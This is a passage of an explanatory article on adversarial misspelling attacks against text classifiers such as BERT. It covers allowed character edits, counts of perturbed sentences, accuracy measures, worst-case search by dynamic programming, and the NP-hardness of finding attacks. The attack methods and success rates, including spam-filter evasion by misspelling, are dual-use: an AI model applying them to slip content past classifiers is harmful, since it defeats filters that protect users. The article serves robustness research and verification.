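# Why independent edits to each word create exponentially many adversarial sentences, and how attacks and defences cope

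## The attack: one small spelling change in any or every word

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. Much of the research on spelling attacks uses sentiment classifiers, which label reviews positive or negative. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Swapping two letters to give "beuatiful" changed the predicted label from positive to negative, and so did dropping the "o" from "downbeat".

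The misspelt review is an adversarial example. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, define this as an altered input on which a model fails in a way the attacker intended, although it handles the original as expected. Attackers usually accept further constraints, such as preserving the meaning and not making a human reader suspicious. Spammers were misspelling words to get past filters, while keeping their message legible, before researchers studied the practice.

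### Four edits and two fixed letters

An edit-distance-one edit is a single small change within a word. The attacker may insert a letter ("beautxiful"), delete one ("beutiful"), substitute one ("beantiful") or swap two neighbours ("beuatiful"). *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these are the four classic typing errors, which occur when a typist catches an extra key, misses a key, hits the wrong one, or lets one hand get ahead of the other.

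Levenshtein distance, which goes back to a 1966 paper by Vladimir Levenshtein, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Swapping two different adjacent letters gives a distance of two. In research on spelling attacks, such a swap counts as one edit, so a defence that covers only Levenshtein distance one in each word misses most swaps.

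In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) allowed the attacker all four operations as long as the first and last letters of each word stayed the same. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable", which drops the last letter of "the" and the first letter of "was".

The condition comes from research on reading. Rawlinson (1976), in *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, concluded that readers identify the middle letters of a word largely independently of their position, while beginnings and endings matter as units. In 2003 a scrambled paragraph spread online with the claim that only the first and last letters need to be in place. Matt Davis, of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, judged this partly true but false as stated. The order of the middle letters also matters, since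 it is all that distinguishes "salt" from "slat".

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much transposed letters slow reading. Thirty students read eighty sentences in which about 40% of the words had transposed letters. They read normal text at 255 words per minute, text with interior transpositions at 227, text with transpositions at the ends of words at 189, and text with transpositions at the beginnings at 163. The rule therefore confines the attacker to the interior of words, where changes slow readers least.

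This claim has weaker support for substitutions. Rayner and colleagues also report a 1975 experiment in which replacing interior letters with similar-looking ones ("pncblem" for "problem") doubled reading time. Dissimilar letters ("prkylem") tripled it, and comprehension suffered. Those examples change two letters per word. The attacker here may change only one, but can replace it with any letter of the alphabet.

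### An edit in every word, or an edit budget

Write a sentence x as its words x₁, x₂, …, x_L, and let B(xᵢ) be the set of allowed versions of the i-th word, including the word itself. The perturbation set B(x), which holds every altered sentence open to the attacker, is then

B(x) = {(z₁, z₂, …, z_L) : zᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) for every i}.

The attacker chooses a version of each word independently, and every combination is allowed, so the set of possible sentences is the product of the sets of versions of each word. If "good" had only the versions "good", "goood" and "gopd", and "film" only "film", "flim" and "fillm", then "good film" would have nine versions. Each further word multiplies the total by its number of versions, so the total grows exponentially with the length of the sentence.

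Pruthi and colleagues had used a much smaller set of perturbations. Their attacker could make at most one or two character edits in the whole sentence, a limit called an edit budget. The attacker could not edit stopwords (very common words such as "the") or words shorter than four letters, and could replace a letter only with one from a neighbouring key. Under a budget, the perturbation set no longer has a product form, meaning it doesn't include every combination of the edits available for each word, because an edit to one word leaves fewer for the others. Jones and colleagues removed the budget and allowed one edit in every word. Their perturbation set contains all of the earlier one.

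Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word with a similar one from a list, such as "films" with "movies". As with typos, the number of possible sentences is the product of the number of options for each word. Any argument that depends only on independent choices for each word therefore applies to both synonyms and typos.

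### Four measures of accuracy

A classifier f can do well on clean text but badly under attack, so researchers need a separate measure for each. Each measure below is a share of the test sentences.

| Measure | A sentence x with true label y counts if | Compared with robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | f(x) = y | never lower |
| Robust accuracy | f(z) = y for every z in B(x) | the same |
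| Attack accuracy | f(a(x)) = y, where a(x) is the one member of B(x) that the attack produced | never lower |
| Certified accuracy | a proof shows that f(z) = y for every z in B(x) | never higher |

Robust accuracy is the measure that matters against a determined attacker. It counts a sentence as correct only if the model is right on every member of B(x). This is hard to compute when B(x) is large, which is why the other two measures exist.

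Attack accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A classifier that is right on all of B(x) is right on whatever the attack produces, so every sentence that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards attack accuracy. Attack accuracy can be higher because an attack can miss a misclassified sentence that a better search would find.

Certified accuracy, by contrast, can underestimate robustness, as Jia and colleagues explain. A typical proof checks a set of outcomes that includes everything the altered sentences can cause, plus some outcomes that none of them causes. If the set contains no errors, the classifier is robust. But an error may be among the extra outcomes, so the proof can fail even when the classifier is robust.

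Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and 50 of these stay correct under every allowed alteration. An attack finds errors for 30 of the 40 vulnerable reviews, and a proof succeeds for 35 of the 50 safe ones. Standard accuracy is then 90%, attack accuracy 60% (if the attack leaves the ten original errors as they are), robust accuracy 50% and certified accuracy 35%. The attack and proof results alone would show only that robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%.

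In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues mainly attacked BERT, a Google language model that they had adapted to film reviews. Its standard accuracy was 90.3%. With a budget of one character, accuracy fell to 45.8%. The attack tried every allowed edit, so this is the robust accuracy for that budget. With two characters, accuracy fell to 24.6%. Here the attack kept the most promising first edit and searched only for a second, so the robust accuracy could be lower still.

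Newer models still perform worse on text with typos. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families texts with 10, 40 or 70 typos per hundred words. Performance fell as typos increased, most on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and least on judging whether one sentence follows from another. We can infer little about the worst case from these results, because the typos were random imitations of human slips and were not chosen to cause errors.

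### Subword tokenisation

For most current language models, a tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, rather than into letters or whole words. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) describes the common method of byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols until it reaches a chosen size. Frequent words become single tokens, and rare strings are split into several.

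A misspelling is usually a rare string. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is one token, but "develoment" becomes "de", "vel" and "oment", and "develfopment" becomes "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and Kong found that character noise disturbs the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping whole words at the same rate.

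Splitting words into fragments, as BERT does, helps the attacker. Pruthi and colleagues found that models that read fragments or characters cope worse with typos than models that look up whole words, the opposite of what they had expected. A whole-word model replaces every unfamiliar spelling with the same "unknown" symbol, so most edits to a word have the same effect. BERT receives a different input for nearly every spelling, so the attacker has many more inputs to try. Edits can also change the number of tokens, which hinders defences that need to compare altered sentences position by position.

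Fragmentation alone harms recent large models less than one might expect. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models correctly spelt arithmetic problems with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% with normal tokens. The smallest model in the same family dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%.

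### Can people still read the altered sentences?

An altered sentence exposes a fault in the classifier only if the correct label stays the same, and editing every word may change it. Some allowed edits produce a different word. Substituting one letter turns "best" into "bust", and a review that calls a film "the bust of the year" is no longer favourable. Changing "not" to "nut" removes a negation. Even if no edit does this, a reader might not understand a sentence in which every word is misspelt.

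The reading studies suggest that people still understand text fairly well when up to about half the words contain errors. Hahn, Bisk and colleagues (2019), in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty in the Presence of Error*, tracked the eyes of sixteen people as they read newspaper texts with errors in 10% or 50% of the words. The errors were either transposed letters or misspellings that real writers had made. Participants answered 72% of the comprehension questions correctly, against 70% in an earlier experiment that used the same texts without errors. They read misspelt words more slowly, and at the higher error rate they read correct words more slowly too. The questions were multiple choice and asked for names, so they tested understanding only coarsely, though scores near 70% show that they were not trivial.

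Other checks used lighter edits. Pruthi and colleagues showed people 50 reviews that their attack had caused a classifier to mislabel, and people judged that 48 had kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), participants judged 94% of texts with one to three changes, mostly to characters, to be understandable and unchanged in meaning. However, they could see the originals, which makes the judgement much easier.

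There is little evidence on how well people understand text in which every word is altered. Rawlinson scrambled the middles of words throughout whole passages, and later recalled that this had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. But scrambling, unlike substitution, keeps all of a word's letters. Rayner and colleagues, however, altered only 40% of the words, and half of their readers still reported a few words they had not understood. The researchers expected readers to have more difficulty if every word were altered.

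Supporters of the large perturbation set have a good answer to part of this criticism. Jones and colleagues call its size a strength and give the example "the moviie waas misreable". This is easy to read, but it has three misspelt words, so a limit of two edits would exclude it. B(x) also contains every lightly misspelt sentence, so a model that is correct on all of B(x) is correct on the readable ones, even if others are unreadable. Visible edits are not a problem in themselves. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) argues that a text that people understand in the same way as the original should get the same prediction.

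Smoother-looking attacks have this problem too. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults chose the original label for 71.86% of texts altered by word-based attacks, compared with 88.78% of unaltered texts.

The answer works better for guarantees than for failures. If a model gets a sentence in B(x) wrong, a person may get it wrong too, and low robust accuracy can then exaggerate the model's weakness. One experiment by Jones and colleagues bears on how often this matters. They tested a BERT model that received its input through one of their encodings, which give many spellings the same representation, and varied the number of words the attacker could edit. On each of six datasets, editing four words was enough to lower accuracy to the level it reached with no limit, so at least for that system, the worst case did not depend on misspelling the whole sentence.

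## How the number of altered sentences grows

"Good film" had nine versions when "good" and "film" had three each, but it has 16,640 when we count every allowed edit. To get the total, we count the different strings each word can become with at most one edit, then multiply the counts for all the words.

### Counting the versions of one word

The first and last letters of a word stay fixed, so two versions of the word differ only if their interior letters differ. The number of different versions depends on the number of interior letters, m, which is at least 1, and the number of runs among them, r. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same letter. The interior of "movie" is "ovi", which has three letters in three runs, and the interior of "good" is "oo", which has two letters in one run.

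Substitutions are the simplest case. Each interior letter can become any of 25 others, which gives 25m different strings.

Deleting any letter from a given run produces the same string, so removing either "o" from "good" leaves "god". Deletions from different runs always produce different strings, so a word with r runs has r distinct deletions. Swapping two equal letters changes nothing, so only swaps at the r−1 boundaries between runs count, and each produces a different string.

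The attacker can insert any of 26 letters into any of the interior's m+1 gaps, so there are 26m+26 ways to insert a letter. Some of them produce the same string. For example, adding an "o" before or after the "o" in "movie" gives "moovie", which counts only once because B(x) is a set of strings.

Inserting a letter directly before an interior copy of itself gives the same string as inserting it at the end of that run of interior copies, so the count leaves out the first kind of insertion to avoid duplicates. Each of the m gaps before an interior letter then has 25 options, and the last gap has all 26, for a total of 25m+26.

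The remaining insertions all produce different strings. Suppose one insertion puts the letter c directly before an interior letter, and another puts a letter in a gap further to the right. At that interior letter's original position, the first string has c and the second still has the original letter. The strings could be equal only if c were a copy of that letter, and the count already excludes that case.

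| Edit | Distinct results | "movie" (m = 3, r = 3) | "good" (m = 2, r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 25m + 26 | 101 | 76 |
| Substitution | 25m | 75 | 50 |
| Deletion | r | 3 | 1 |
| Swap | r − 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No edit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50m + 26 + 2r | 182 | 128 |

The rows can be added because no string appears in two of them. Insertions lengthen the word, deletions shorten it, substitutions change the letter at exactly one position, and swaps change the letters at exactly two. If no two adjacent interior letters are equal, then r = m and the total simplifies to 26(2m+1).

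The formula applies only to words with at least one interior letter. A two-letter word such as "is" allows only insertions, so it has 27 versions including itself. A one-letter word has no interior, so it is never changed.

The separate counts are known results in coding theory, the study of how to store or send data so that errors can be corrected. A code can correct a given type of error only if no damaged string could have come from two different originals, so coding theorists need to know how many strings an error can produce. *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (Pi and Zhang, 2025) gives a new proof of Levenshtein's result that the number of distinct strings produced by insertions depends on the original string's length but not on its letters. For one insertion into a string of m letters from an alphabet of 26, the formula gives 1 + 25(m+1) = 25m + 26 strings.

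The number of strings that deletions and swaps produce does depend on the letters. Ye and Ge (2025), in *On the Maximum Size of Codes Under the Damerau-Levenshtein Metric*, state that for a string with r runs, one deletion gives r strings and at most one adjacent swap also gives r, counting the unchanged string. Together these make up the 2r in the total. Gabrys, Yaakobi and Milenkovic (2016), in *Codes in the Damerau Distance for Deletion and Adjacent Transposition Correction*, give the same 2r for strings of zeros and ones. Their example, 00110, has three runs and yields six strings.

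The short program in Norvig's *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007) provides an independent check of the formula. It lists every string one edit away from a word, including edits to the first and last letters. A word of n letters has 54n+25 raw edits, usually with a few duplicates among them. For the eight letters of "somthing", the raw number is 457, but the program finds 442 distinct strings, including "somthing" itself. If all eight letters are treated as interior, the formula being checked also gives 50×8 + 26 + 2×8 = 442.

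Fixing the first and last letters of "somthing" leaves six letters to edit and 338 versions, 104 fewer than without the rule. The reduction is 104 for any word of three or more letters with no identical adjacent letters, so the rule removes a larger share of the versions of short words. "The" falls from 182 versions to 78, and "miserable" from 494 to 390.

The limit of one edit per word matters far more. "Something" has 494 versions within one edit if every letter can be changed. Norvig's program finds 90,902 within two edits.

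### The count for "the movie was miserable"

None of the four words has equal neighbouring letters in its interior, so the short form of the formula applies.

| Word | Interior letters | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 26 × 3 = 78 |
| movie | 3 | 26 × 7 = 182 |
| was | 1 | 26 × 3 = 78 |
| miserable | 7 | 26 × 15 = 390 |

The product is 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320. Jones and colleagues report the same total for the sentence but give no formula for single words. The match confirms that the derivation above counts the same set as theirs, with 26 lowercase letters, fixed outer letters, duplicates removed and the unchanged word included.

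The agreement depends on removing duplicate insertions. Keeping them would add m versions to each word's count, an increase of less than 2% for any of these four words. But the errors compound when the counts are multiplied, so the product would be 458,370,245, about 6% too high. For a sentence of twenty words like "movie", it would be 39% too high.

The attacker can insert letters but not spaces, so an edit never splits a word or joins two. Each combination of word versions therefore gives a different sentence, and just 728 versions of single words produce 431,842,320 distinct sentences.

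### How many words the altered sentences change

Of the 78 versions of "the", one is the original and 77 are altered. The other words have 181, 77 and 389 altered versions. Multiplying the numbers of altered versions in each of the six pairs of words, then adding the products, gives the number of sentences in which exactly two words change. "The" and "movie" contribute 77 × 181 = 13,937, "movie" and "miserable" contribute 181 × 389 = 70,409, and the six pairs together give 164,118.

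| Words altered | Sentences | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | under 0.000001% |
| 1 | 724 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 164,118 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 14,222,516 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 417,454,961 | 96.7% |

In about 97% of the sentences in the set, all four words are altered, because the unaltered form is only one of each word's many versions (one of 78 for "the" and one of 390 for "miserable").

The same method works for any sentence and any edit budget. Let nᵢ be the number of versions of the i-th word. The number of sentences with exactly j altered words is

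N_j = the sum, over every choice of j words, of the product of (nᵢ − 1) for the chosen words.

If the attacker may alter at most k words, the perturbation set has N₀ + N₁ + … + N_k members. When every word has the same number of versions, n, this becomes

1 + L(n−1) + C(L,2)(n−1)² + … + C(L,k)(n−1)^k,

where L is the number of words and C(L,j) is the number of ways to choose j of them.

Adding up every choice of words one by one would be slow for a long sentence, but there is a shortcut. Multiply out the expression

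(1 + (n₁−1)t)(1 + (n₂−1)t) … (1 + (n_L−1)t).

Each bracket stands for one word. Taking the 1 leaves the word alone, and taking the other term alters it and adds a factor of t, so the coefficient of t^j is N_j. Setting t = 1 turns each bracket into nᵢ and gives the full product again. A computer can multiply the brackets one at a time, so it can find the exact size of the set even when the set is too large to list.

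Changing at most two words of "the movie was miserable" gives 1 + 724 + 164,118 = 164,843 possible sentences, including the original, or 0.04% of the full set.

Most sentences in the full set are also much more heavily altered than those in most of the reading experiments, which put errors in at most half of the words. For a sentence of twenty words, each with 182 versions, about 90% of the altered sentences change all twenty words, and roughly four in every billion billion change ten or fewer.

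### Growth with the length of the sentence

Adding words increases the number of altered sentences much faster than making words longer. Each extra interior letter adds 52 versions of a word if it differs from its neighbours, but an extra three-letter word multiplies the number of sentences by 78. The nine-letter word "miserable" has 390 versions, while three three-letter words have 78 × 78 × 78 = 474,552 combinations.

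Every word of three or more letters has at least 78 versions, so a sentence of L such words has at least 78^L versions. The table assumes 182 versions per word, the number for "movie", and compares the growth when every word can be altered with the growth when at most two words can be altered.

| Words in the sentence | At most two altered | Any number altered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 197,291 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
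| 10 | 1,476,056 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| 20 | 6,228,211 | 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 40 | 25,560,821 | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ |

Going from 20 words to 40 roughly quadruples the middle column, because the number of pairs of words grows with the square of the length. The same change squares the right-hand column. If at most k words can be edited, for a fixed k, the number of altered sentences grows roughly as the k-th power of the length. Pruthi and colleagues give the same rate for an exhaustive search over k edits. Their attack fixed the first edit before looking for a second, which keeps the amount of work proportional to the length of the sentence.

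A budget therefore changes the kind of growth as well as the size of the set. A computer can list six million sentences, but checking all 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ versions of the 20-word sentence would take about 5 × 10²⁸ years at a billion sentences per second.

### Published sizes for film reviews

Jones and colleagues calculated the number of altered versions for SST-2, a standard collection of short extracts from film reviews labelled positive or negative. An extract has 10⁹⁷ altered versions on average if every word can have one edit, and 5 million if at most two words can be edited.

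Jia and colleagues report how many versions of a review synonym substitution can produce in IMDB, a collection of film reviews, some of them hundreds of words long. The median review has 10³¹ versions, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

Synonyms give the attacker far fewer options per word than typos do. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes for a word, so no word had more than nine versions, counting the original. They used only substitutes that a language model scored as plausible in context. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 had no substitutes. The number of altered reviews is still huge because the reviews are long. With typos, much shorter texts reach the same counts. At 182 versions per word, a 14-word text has more than 10³¹ versions, a 120-word text has more than 10²⁷¹, and a 300-word review would have about 10⁶⁷⁸.

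The SST-2 and IMDB figures are also hard to compare because one is a mean and the other a median. The mean and median can be extremely far apart for numbers that grow exponentially with length.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews, every word has 182 versions, one review has 43 words, and the other 999 have 20 words each. The long review has about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ altered versions, and each of the others has about 1.6 × 10⁴⁵. The mean is about 1.5 × 10⁹⁴, which is the long review's count divided by 1,000, because the other counts are too small to affect it noticeably. The median is about 1.6 × 10⁴⁵, and the mean would be the same without the long review.

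The SST-2 average of 10⁹⁷ almost certainly reflects a few long reviews in this way. The average under the two-word budget supports this reading, because the count then grows only with the square of a review's length, which keeps the average closer to the count for a typical review. At 182 versions per word, an 18-word review has about 5 million versions with at most two words altered, which matches the published average. With no limit on altered words, the same review has about 5 × 10⁴⁰ versions. The match is rough because real words vary in length, but no plausible correction would raise 10⁴⁰ to 10⁹⁷ for a review that short.

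The largest count for any single review is at least the mean and at most the mean multiplied by the number of reviews. If the mean of 10⁹⁷ covered 10,000 reviews, the largest count would lie between 10⁹⁷ and 10¹⁰¹.

A mean would also have been misleading for IMDB. The largest count alone, divided by the 50,000 reviews, would make the mean at least 2 × 10²⁶⁶, although half of the reviews have 10³¹ versions or fewer. Using the median avoids this problem, as does averaging the exponents instead of the counts. In the imaginary collection of 1,000 reviews, the average exponent is 45.3, close to the 45.2 of a 20-word review.

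## Why size alone does not make the worst case hard to find

The 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable" combine only 728 spellings of single words. How hard it is to find the most damaging version depends on how the classifier combines the words. For some classifiers, an attacker can find it by looking at each of the 728 spellings once. For others, nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

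A word lattice stores such a set compactly, as points joined by arrows. A four-word sentence needs five points in a row, with one arrow from each point to the next for every version of the word between them. Every path from the first point to the last spells one sentence, so 728 arrows represent the whole perturbation set. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, point to earlier uses of lattices in speech recognition and translation, where programs process exponentially many candidate sentences without listing them.

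### Scores that add up word by word

Take a classifier with two labels, and let the margin s(z) be its score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, so the worst sentence is the one with the lowest margin. (With more labels, the attacker repeats the search for each wrong label.) Suppose the margin is a constant plus one term per word:

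s(z) = s₀ + g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + … + g_L(z_L).

A linear classifier that gives every spelling a fixed weight has this form.

Choosing the version vᵢ with the lowest value of gᵢ at each position i gives the worst sentence. Any sentence z in B(x) has gᵢ(zᵢ) ≥ gᵢ(vᵢ) at every position, and adding these inequalities gives s(z) ≥ s(v₁, …, v_L), so no sentence in B(x) has a lower margin than (v₁, …, v_L). That sentence is itself in B(x), because B(x) contains every combination.

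Here are some invented values for "good film", with three versions of each word and s₀ = 0.

| Version of "good" | Term | Version of "film" | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | film | 0.1 |
| goood | 1.2 | flim | −0.3 |
| gopd | 0.4 | fillm | −0.6 |

The original sentence has a margin of 2.1. "gopd" and "fillm" have the lowest terms, which together give a margin of −0.2. The sentence with both misspellings is the only one of the nine that the classifier gets wrong, and six values are enough to find it.

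A limit on the number of edits adds little work. The attacker calculates how far the best edit to each word lowers the margin, then makes the edits that lower it most, up to the limit. Here "gopd" lowers the margin by 1.6 and "fillm" by 0.7, so with one edit the attacker's best choice is "gopd film", with a margin of 0.5.

A neural network's score is rarely additive, but an attacker can approximate it with one that is. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that the best attack on a network's linear approximation can be found word by word. That attack can work poorly on the network itself, because replacing a word may move its representation well outside the region where the approximation is good. In their test on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, an attack of this kind succeeded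 on 9.1% of reviews, while one that tried each replacement on the network itself succeeded on 45.0%.

### Scores that link neighbouring words

A classifier that looks at pairs of adjacent words can tell "not good" from "good". Its margin has a further term hᵢ(zᵢ, zᵢ₊₁) for each pair of neighbours:

s(z) = s₀ + g₁(z₁) + … + g_L(z_L) + h₁(z₁, z₂) + … + h_{L−1}(z_{L−1}, z_L).

Choosing each word separately can now miss the worst case. Suppose the pair "gopd fillm" adds 0.5 to the margin in the table, "goood flim" subtracts 1.0, and the other pairs change nothing. Separate choices still produce "gopd fillm", with a margin of 0.3, even though "goood flim" has a lower margin of −0.1.

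Dynamic programming finds the right answer. It works from left to right and stores, for each version of the current word, the lowest total of any partial sentence ending in that version:

M₁(v) = s₀ + g₁(v)

Mᵢ₊₁(w) = gᵢ₊₁(w) + the minimum over v of [Mᵢ(v) + hᵢ(v, w)].

The lowest value of M_L is the worst margin. The method is exact because the later terms depend on the earlier words only through the current word. Every continuation therefore adds the same amount to any two partial sentences that end in the same version of that word, so the method can drop the one with the higher total.

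For "good film", the algorithm stores totals of 0.5 for "film" (after "gopd"), −0.1 for "flim" (after "goood") and 0.3 for "fillm" (after "gopd"). If a third word followed, it would continue from these three totals instead of from nine sentences.

The algorithm examines n₁n₂ + n₂n₃ + … + n_{L−1}n_L pairs of versions of neighbouring words, where nᵢ is the number of versions of the i-th word and L is the number of words. For "the movie was miserable", that is 58,812 pairs. For twenty words with 182 versions each, it is 629,356 pairs, although the versions form 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ sentences. If at most k words can be edited, the algorithm keeps separate totals for each number of edits used so far, which multiplies the work by at most k + 1.

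If each term depends on w consecutive words, the work grows roughly as L × n^w, which is linear in sentence length but exponential in w. For the same twenty words, three-word terms require checking about 109 million combinations. When every word can affect every other, dynamic programming saves no work over exhaustive search.

Most neural text classifiers have such links between distant words. Even the simplest model that Jia and colleagues tested has them, because it averages the vectors representing the words and passes the average through a small network that can respond to combinations of words. In models with attention, the network computes a relevance score for each word, then divides the exponential of that score by the sum of the exponentials for all words to get the word's weight. Raising one word's score therefore lowers the weight of all the others, however far away they are.

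### Two edits that help separately and hurt together

A small network is enough to make the effect of one edit depend on another. Let a be 1 if the attacker changes "good" to "goood" and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for "film" and "flim". The network uses a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its margin is

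1 + a + b − 4 × ReLU(a + b − 1).

| Sentence | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| good film | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| goood film | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| good flim | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| goood flim | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each edit alone raises the classifier's confidence in the correct label, but the two together cause an error. An attacker who tries one edit at a time and keeps only those that lower this confidence would reject both and miss the error.

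Dynamic programming would still solve this example, since the two words are neighbours. But a ReLU can just as easily respond to a combination of edits spread across a whole sentence. Suppose there are L possible edits, and aᵢ is 1 if the attacker makes edit i and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(a₁ + … + a_L − (L − 1)) is 1 if the attacker makes all L edits and 0 otherwise. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs gets no hint of this combination before trying it, while one who can read the weights finds it immediately. It is harder to tell whether reading the weights always makes the search easy.

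### A classifier that evaluates a logical formula

There is almost certainly no fast method that finds the worst case for every classifier, because a classifier can encode 3-SAT, a logic problem for which no fast general method is known. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three terms by "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes every clause true.

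Any such formula can be turned into a text classifier:

1. Use one word for each variable. The words can all be the same, so three variables give the sentence "movie movie movie".
2. Give the correct spelling the value 0, for false, and all 181 altered spellings the value 1, for true. Each assignment of true and false now corresponds to at least one sentence in B(x).
3. For each clause, add up the values of its three terms, counting a negated variable as 1 minus its value. Call the total t. A ReLU computes ReLU(1 − t), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
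4. Set the margin to the number of false clauses minus ½.

The margin is negative only when no clause is false, so the classifier makes an error on some sentence in B(x) exactly when the formula has a solution. If the correctly spelt sentence already gives a solution, no search is needed.

Take the formula

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or C) and (A or not B or C) and (A or B or not C).

Writing a, b and c for the values of the three words, the margin is

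ReLU(1 − a − b − c) + ReLU(a − b − c) + ReLU(b − a − c) + ReLU(c − a − b) − ½.

With no edits, only the first clause is false and the margin is ½. Editing one word makes that clause true and another false, so the margin stays at ½. Editing any two words, or all three, makes every clause true and lowers the margin to −½.

Building the classifier takes little time even for a long formula. A fast general method for deciding whether any altered sentence causes an error would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so the attacker's problem is NP-hard. It is also in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, because running the classifier once confirms that a proposed sentence causes an error. Having both properties makes the problem NP-complete.

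An attacker can prove that a classifier is vulnerable by producing one adversarial sentence, but complexity theorists do not expect a defender to have a comparably short proof of robustness for every robust classifier.

### Checking the published proofs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used the same kind of construction to prove that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, so they also had to exclude the values in between. For this they added the expression

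ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, the step fails. At x = ½ both terms are zero, which the condition allows. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every formula appears to have a solution.

The proof can be repaired by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero. This expression equals x up to ½ and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The theorem still holds, and the difficulty does not arise for text, because the attacker chooses from a list of spellings.

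Lei and colleagues prove that discrete text attacks are hard by reduction from a different problem, subset sum, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target W. In their construction, each original word contributes one of the numbers and its replacements contribute zero. The attacker wants the total, S, to be as close as possible to W. The printed formula maximises the distance between S and W when it should minimise it, but adding a minus sign corrects this.

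Two ReLUs are enough to turn this idea into a classifier. The margin

ReLU(S − W) + ReLU(W − S) − ½

is negative only if S = W. So a model that merely adds up one number per word can already be NP-hard to attack if a tiny network follows the sum. This version is hard only when the numbers are very large, since dynamic programming over the possible totals is fast for small ones. The classifier built from 3-SAT has no such escape, because the weights on its words are only −1, 0 and 1.

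### What NP-completeness implies in 2026

NP-completeness rules out a fast general method only if P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked that quickly can also be solved that quickly.

Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, while Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in November that one is "not far".

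On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that only add and multiply. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this statement as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Proving it does not settle whether P ≠ NP.

Another result from 2026 weakens the inference from NP-hardness to exponential running time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. In the classifiers built from 3-SAT, each word is a variable, so the search time need not multiply by a fixed factor with every extra word.

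This makes no practical difference to an attacker so far. OpenAI announced its own algorithm for the same problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst possible classifier, and training need not produce one that resembles a hard formula. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a naive check could require going through 2^300 cases, but their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. Those networks were tiny compared with language models. In 2019, Huang and colleagues still described scaling up verification as an open challenge, and they used interval bounds, which are faster but less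 exact.

### When a greedy search is provably close

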